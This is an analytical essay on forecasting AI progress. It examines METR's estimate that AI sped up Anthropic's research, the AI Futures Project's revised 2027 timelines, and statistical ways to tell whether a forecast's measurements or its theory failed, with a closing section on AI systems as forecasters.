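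ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He wrote that AI was speeding up research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He thought revealing the causes of the speed-up would have harmed the company commercially and helped others go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

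### Other explanations for the speed-up

Inputs other than training compute could have contributed. Mother Jones, an American magazine, reports that critics of the most alarming forecasts point to the huge sums of money and computing power behind recent gains, which may not continue. METR's finding about training compute covers only part of this objection, because a company can also hire more researchers, buy more data or run more experiments, and Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year. METR still thought AI was the main cause after seeing headcount and compute figures, but the public cannot repeat that comparison. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, so METR could not say whether that division had changed.

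The old rate might also be a poor baseline. METR warns that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary rate look like an acceleration. When METR included models from every developer, the speed-up was only 1.4, smaller than for Anthropic's models alone. One explanation METR offers is that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would favour the smaller estimate. Another is that Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do, in which case the estimate from Anthropic's models could be better.

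The index could instead exaggerate the improvement. Its tasks have answers that are easy to check, and METR says the link between performance on such tasks and broader ability is uncertain. Many of Anthropic's benchmarks are also close to saturation, so the measured rate of improvement increasingly depends on the few that are not.

If AI assistance is the main cause, OpenAI should show a similar speed-up, because its researchers also use AI agents heavily. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI found only a small increase in its rate of progress on a measure like METR's. The two companies use different benchmarks and their agents may differ in how well they help with research, so this doesn't refute METR. But it makes the figure of 1.7 less likely to hold for the whole industry.

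Critics have also questioned METR's independence because it needs the AI companies' cooperation. One member of the team received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

### Back to 2027

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts again. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) interpreted METR's estimates to mean that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, a level *AI 2027* reaches five months later. Less than three months earlier, in even the group's most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 had been less than 4%.

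This doesn't contradict the August grade of 70% to 90%, which averaged many metrics. The five-month lead applies only to the speed-up from AI, and in February the group had graded AI's uplift to software research as behind schedule.

Lifland and colleagues stress that making progress 1.7 times as fast is much harder than making employees 1.7 times as productive. If half of normal progress comes from growth in training compute, which AI assistance leaves unchanged, the other half would have to go 2.4 times as fast, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 2.4 = 1.7.

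The November forecasts concern a Superhuman AI Researcher. A company has one when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030. Now all the forecasters in the group expected it in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. Their methods gave these dates:

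| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Existing model, keeping only runs with a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |

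The first method runs the model many times with different parameters and discards every run that does not match METR's result, a speed-up of 1.7. This treats 1.7 as exact, although METR's range is wide. Suppose, for example, that 4% of runs have a speed-up of 1.7 and the rest have 1.2. Filtering raises the chance of 1.7 from 4% to 100%. But if METR's evidence is ten times as likely when the true figure is 1.7 as when it is 1.2, the chance rises only to 29%. If the evidence is 50 times as likely, the chance rises to 68%.

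The group ran a second version that also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, and it gave later dates. Several of the other methods use Anthropic's own data or its staff's estimates, so the methods are less independent than they look. Lifland and colleagues warned that they had written quickly and might have made modelling errors, though they thought these were unlikely to change the main conclusions. They also considered why their model had been wrong but reached no firm answer, so they had changed the forecast without knowing which part of the theory had failed.

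The forecasters had to make some revision because their old model gave the measured speed-up a very low probability, but how far to revise was a matter of judgement. METR's report was the largest single influence on the new forecast, and its 80% share for AI was a guess that outsiders could not check. A skeptic quoted by Mother Jones said the report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR and is alarmed by the same trend, also called for far more and better concrete evidence.

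In a later post, Zvi agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worried that some people were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of one possibility. He also thought they should have revised their forecasts months earlier, since the companies had already been reporting faster progress. Kokotajlo's forecasts moved to earlier dates in April, August and November. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, all three would go the same way one time in four, so this is only weak evidence that he had been reacting too slowly.

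## How can one tell what is at fault, and what have forecasters changed?

After METR's study of Anthropic, the AI Futures Project changed its forecasts without finding out which part of its model had failed. Forecasters have four ways to look for the fault. They can measure the same thing with an independent instrument, rerun the old theory with the true inputs, check whether a proposed correction predicts something new, or see whether the gap varies with its suspected cause. Each test can mislead, and for AI the necessary data are often missing.

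### A second instrument

If a gap comes from a faulty instrument, one that works differently probably won't show it. Bayes' rule, which turns evidence into a revised probability, gives the size of the change in belief. Suppose a forecaster starts at even odds between faulty measurement and faulty theory. She thinks a second instrument would still show the gap with probability 0.2 if measurement was at fault, since both instruments could be wrong, and 0.9 if the theory was. The second instrument shows the gap. The chance that measurement was at fault is now

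(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.10 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 18%.

If the gap had disappeared, the chance that measurement was at fault would have risen to 89%. The result also depends on her starting belief. If she had been 80% sure that measurement was at fault, seeing the gap again would have lowered that to 47%.

The figure of 0.2 is a judgement about how independent the two instruments are. The more faults they share, the less she learns.

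| Chance of seeing the gap again if measurement was at fault | Chance that measurement was at fault, once the gap reappears |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 36% |
| 0.9 | 50% |

There are few independent measures of AI progress. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, collected 71 quantitative findings about AI progress and found that 52 came from METR's time-horizon work. Measuring again with the same tasks does little to show whether those tasks are sound. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) offers a partly independent check by combining many benchmarks into one scale. But developers train their models on easily graded problems of the kind that most benchmarks contain, so this scale and METR's time horizons could both exaggerate progress.

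An updated test suite also needs to be compared with the old one. Costa compared results for seven models that METR had measured on both its original suite and version 1.1, and found that a tenfold rise in time horizon on the old suite corresponds to about a 16-fold rise on the new one. With so few models, the true figure could be anywhere from about 10-fold to 25-fold.

Even an independent second instrument can't show which part of a theory is wrong, or rule out that the theory and the first instrument are both wrong.

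### The old theory with the true inputs

Rerunning a theory with the true inputs shows whether a forecast missed because its inputs were wrong or because the theory was, as it did for past climate projections. This works only if the forecaster recorded the assumed inputs and someone later measured the actual ones. Even then, an accurate result can be misleading, because two errors inside the theory may cancel.

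Outsiders usually can't run this test on forecasts based on training compute. Costa examined a selection of 62 AI systems. Of these, 43 had estimates of training compute and 26 had METR time horizons, but only seven had both. None of the closed models released in 2026 had a compute estimate. Developers choose what to disclose, so the seven may not be typical.

### What does the correction predict?

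The philosopher Imre Lakatos argued around 1970 that scientists rarely abandon a theory's central claims after one failure. They change the surrounding assumptions instead, which he thought was often reasonable. He called a series of changes progressive if it predicted new facts and some of them turned out to be true, and degenerating if it only explained away past failures.

Proposing that Neptune existed was progressive because astronomers could calculate where to look for it. Vulcan was a respectable proposal for the same reason, but it would have become degenerating if astronomers had responded to every failed search by claiming that the planet was smaller or harder to see than they had thought.

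Lakatos set no deadline for a theory to produce a successful prediction, so its defenders can always ask for more time. A wrong correction can also predict something true by luck.

Both sides of the AI debate have proposed corrections that later data could contradict. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) reanalyses METR's results using a model that separates base ability from reasoning, and argues that growth is levelling off or possibly linear. METR's November doubling time of 3.6 months is evidence against that. The AI Futures Project's August model assigned a very low probability to AI speeding up progress as much as METR estimated in November. If METR was right, the skeptics' model and the optimists' model both predicted too little progress. Their supporters could say that a plateau will come later, or that the AI Futures Project's next model will do better, but nobody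 can test either claim unless it includes a date or a number.

### Does the gap vary with the cause?

If a suspected cause contributes to the gap, the gap should usually be larger where that cause is stronger. The shortage of solar neutrinos varied with their energy, which helped physicists narrow down the explanation. This test is weaker when something else changes at the same time. The number of experiments each OpenAI researcher ran rose through 2026 as use of the company's coding agent increased, but OpenAI notes that its available compute had also grown greatly. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would have to compare researchers with similar compute but different access to agents.

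### "Almost right" and "only wrong about the timing"

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts disagreed about how the cold war was going and what would happen next, which made him wonder what "expert" meant (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). He spent about two decades collecting forecasts from experts on politics and economics, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

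When their forecasts failed, many experts kept their theories. They said that the predicted event had almost happened or still would, that an outside shock had upset the forecast, or that they had made the safer mistake. Many had told Tetlock in advance how far a failed forecast should change their minds, but then changed them much less. Experts whose forecasts came true seldom considered that they might almost have been wrong.

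These excuses are sometimes true. For example, a model passed the AI Digest survey's forecast for SWE-bench Verified a little over three months late. The claim that a forecast was "only wrong about the timing" is useful when it comes with a new date. The AI Futures Project gave new dates when it graded *AI 2027*, but much of the self-driving car industry did not. Between 2017 and 2022, people in the industry were extremely confident that cars would soon drive themselves without help, and some companies, such as Cruise, have since given up.

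Skeptics can also fail to revise their forecasts when the evidence changes. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* predicts that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people) will neither exist nor be imminent on that date. One of its reasons was that AI systems did badly on ARC-AGI and ARC-AGI-2, puzzle tests that people find easy. GPT-6 Astra has since done well on a later test in the series. The forecast may still be right, and it has other reasons behind it, such as the simple mistakes models make in everyday use. But a skeptic who stays just as confident after losing a main reason is making the same mistake as an optimist who moves a deadline and changes nothing else.

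Both sides could make excuses about OpenAI's Navier–Stokes claim. If mathematicians find an error in the proof, optimists can say that AI almost solved a Millennium problem. If the proof holds, skeptics can say that this problem happened to suit computers. Either excuse could be true, but it wouldn't improve the original forecast's score.

### Testing the gap between benchmarks and company records

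The same four tests could show why agents inside OpenAI succeed on much shorter tasks than benchmarks imply.

| Test | Data needed | What a result would show |
|---|---|---|
| Independent instrument | Human grades for a random sample of agent sessions, including those with unclear outcomes | If people and OpenAI's AI classifier disagree often, mismeasured success explains part of the gap |
| True inputs | Times for OpenAI's own staff on the same tasks, and METR horizons for the exact models they used | If METR's curve then predicts the agents' success, wrong inputs caused the gap |
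| New prediction | Success rates for the next six months, with forecasts recorded beforehand | Explanations that forecast badly lose support |
| Varying cause | Success rates by task length, split by type of work, model and clarity of instructions | If the gap is widest on unclear tasks, unclear instructions are a likely cause |

A prediction for April 2027 shows how hard it may be to tell explanations apart. If the difference comes only from constant factors, such as staff working ten times as fast as METR's baseliners, horizons inside OpenAI should grow as fast as METR's, doubling every 3.6 months. If the gap is widening, they might keep doubling every five months, as they did between March and October. Extending the October curve by six months gives these success rates on tasks of four to eight hours:

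| Explanation | Doubling time | Success in April 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant gap | 3.6 months | 54% |
| Widening gap | 5 months | 48% |

A change in the jobs researchers delegate could easily move the rate by six points, so OpenAI would have to compare the same mix of work in both periods. Small samples would also make the comparison less certain. In September, OpenAI left out any point on its chart with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users, but a success rate near 50% measured on 50 sessions is still uncertain by about 14 points either way.

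The limits OpenAI put on work with Astra on 7 August could serve as a rough experiment. In the reinforcement-learning work OpenAI analysed, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models then fell by 59% in a week. Researchers moved much of that computing power to other models, so the total hardly changed. If these limits are the reason the 80% horizon grew so little from June to October, success should have stalled mainly where researchers switched from Astra to weaker models. This could be checked using weekly success rates for each model.

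### What forecasters changed

Forecasters report several changes to their methods, but there is little evidence that the changes improved accuracy. Too few AGI forecasts have known outcomes to judge forecasters' calibration, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study that language models drafted and staff checked.

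**Thinking in log-odds.** Todd realised that a rise in a test score from 2% to 4% is like a rise from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%. Log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) where p is the share of tasks solved, express almost the same idea without ever predicting a score above 100%. Going from 2% to 4% slightly more than doubles the odds of success, and the same step in log-odds takes 10% to about 18.5%, 60% to about 75% and 90% to about 95%.

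Todd says his forecasts became more accurate after he corrected this mistake. He had also begun to trust the faster trend since 2024, so one can't tell from his record which change helped. Results on FrontierMath suggest that the scale matters less than the starting point. The table shows what a forecaster would have predicted for September 2026 by extending the growth of 2025.

| Score used for the start of 2025 | Extended in percentage points | Extended in log-odds |
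|---|---|---|
| 2%, before o3 | 70% | 91% |
| 24%, after o3 | 53% | 55% |

The actual score was 94%, though on the corrected version of the test. Using log-odds improves the forecast a lot from the lower starting point but hardly at all from the higher one. A forecaster could justify either starting point, because OpenAI announced o3 less than two weeks before 2025 began.

The AI Digest forecasts for FrontierMath give some direct evidence that starting from current scores makes forecasts more accurate. The median miss was about a third as large for forecasts made after the o3 announcement as for those made before it. This evidence comes from one question, and respondents were not randomly assigned to old or new information.

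**Using several anchors.** Lifland and colleagues each choose how much weight to give their time-horizon, uplift and revenue methods. They added the last two partly because people disagree about how quickly time-horizon growth will itself speed up, which can change the forecast enormously. Averaging reduces error most when the methods make different mistakes. If three equally uncertain estimates have errors with correlation r, the error of their average is

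error of one estimate × √((1 + 2r)/3).

Averaging three estimates reduces the error to 58% of a single estimate's if their errors are unrelated, but only to 93% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. Nobody can yet check whether the new approach is more accurate, because no company is known to have an Automated Coder.

**Updating publicly in both directions.** Early in 2026 Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, explained why many people had moved their AGI forecasts later. One reason, given in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, was that training on mathematics and code had not made models much better at messier work. Evidence of faster progress arrived as he finished. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin called his earlier explanation possibly "the worst-timed thing I've ever published" and explained why forecasts had moved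 earlier again. He still listed evidence that AGI could take longer, including that AI struggles to run a business.

Such updates show what changed a forecaster's mind, but two reversals in a year don't show whether the latest forecast is better. Some changes in forecasts may not reflect new evidence. In a large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier between two rounds, to 2047. Sarma and colleagues note that rewording such a question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

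**Recording forecasts in advance** makes their accuracy measurable, and publishing the questions lets others find mistakes. When the Forecasting Research Institute introduced its three-year LEAP panel, a critic noticed an error in how it had framed one question. The institute corrected its report, according to comments on *Introducing LEAP*. It also hopes to identify the most accurate panelists and see what they think about other topics.

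Choosing forecasters by their track record works in geopolitics. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a 2015 study found that superforecasters could judge events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. This approach is less certain to work for AI, where superforecasters did worse than domain experts on the benchmark questions in the 2022 tournament.

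**Collecting data on real work.** METR's 2025 trial of programmers has already corrected beliefs about current AI. Company records are still too new for anyone to compare forecasts that used them with forecasts that didn't.

### AI systems as forecasters of AI

On ordinary questions, AI systems are now roughly level with skilled human forecasters. The Hindustan Times reports that on 5 September 2026 an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and that others came second and fifth. AI systems have improved faster than forecast. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would pass its professional forecasters by mid-2027, but the professionals' lead had almost gone by that summer.

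The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* supports its claim by reporting that a difference like the one observed would arise 41% of the time if Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* objects that the questions with known answers are mostly short-term. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the comparison, but its objection matters to anyone who wants a forecast of AI in 2030.

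AI forecasters, like human ones, tend to expect too little from AI. Early in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem during the year, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten. Staff at the Forecasting Research Institute told the blog that asking an AI forecaster to assume fast progress doesn't fix this, because it then gives higher numbers for every AI question without working out what fast progress would imply. About a year earlier, the institute had found AI systems much worse at conditional questions, such as how likely one event is if another happens first.

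Forecasts of research results are weak too. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 4,760 scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026. GPT-5.4 was right 79% of the time when picking which of four possible methods led to an advance, but only 49% of the time when predicting whether an advance would happen by a given date. Always answering "no" to the date questions would have scored 57%.

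The models also predicted that advances would come later than they did, by an average of 9.5 months for GPT-5.4. The design of the test may have produced much of this error, which resembles the human bias. GPT-5.4's training data ended in August 2025 and every advance appeared by March 2026, so a sensible guess could be at most about seven months too early but many years too late. The test left out advances that had not happened by March, for which a late date might have been right.

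A closer test of AI research is whether models can predict the results of experiments. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had models propose 288 changes to machine-learning programs and ran the changed programs. Five models then predicted how much each change would raise or lower the program's score. Claude Opus 5.5 did best: it got the direction right for 82% of the changes, and its predictions accounted for about half the variation in results (R² = 0.49). The weakest model, Kimi K3, had an R² of 0.13.

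Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate the size of changes, since Opus 5.5 predicted only about 0.61 units of change for each unit that occurred. But a perfectly calibrated forecaster with incomplete information would also do this, because it can't foresee everything that makes a result unusually large. The reverse comparison shows how far to trust a prediction. Dividing R² by the slope gives

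0.49 ÷ 0.61 ≈ 0.80,

so when Opus 5.5 predicted one unit of change, the average result was about 0.8 units. By that measure its predictions were somewhat too large, and the same calculation gives 0.62 to 0.72 for the other four models. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that AI systems are biased against expecting large gains.

Astral Codex Ten gives two explanations for the repeated underestimates of AI progress. The underestimates may amount to one piece of bad luck, since most AI capabilities rise together. Or good forecasters' usual method, which is to start from historical rates and adjust them slightly, may work badly for AI. If luck is the explanation, future forecasts should be too high about as often as they are too low. If the method is at fault, they should continue to be too low, even on questions with largely unrelated outcomes.
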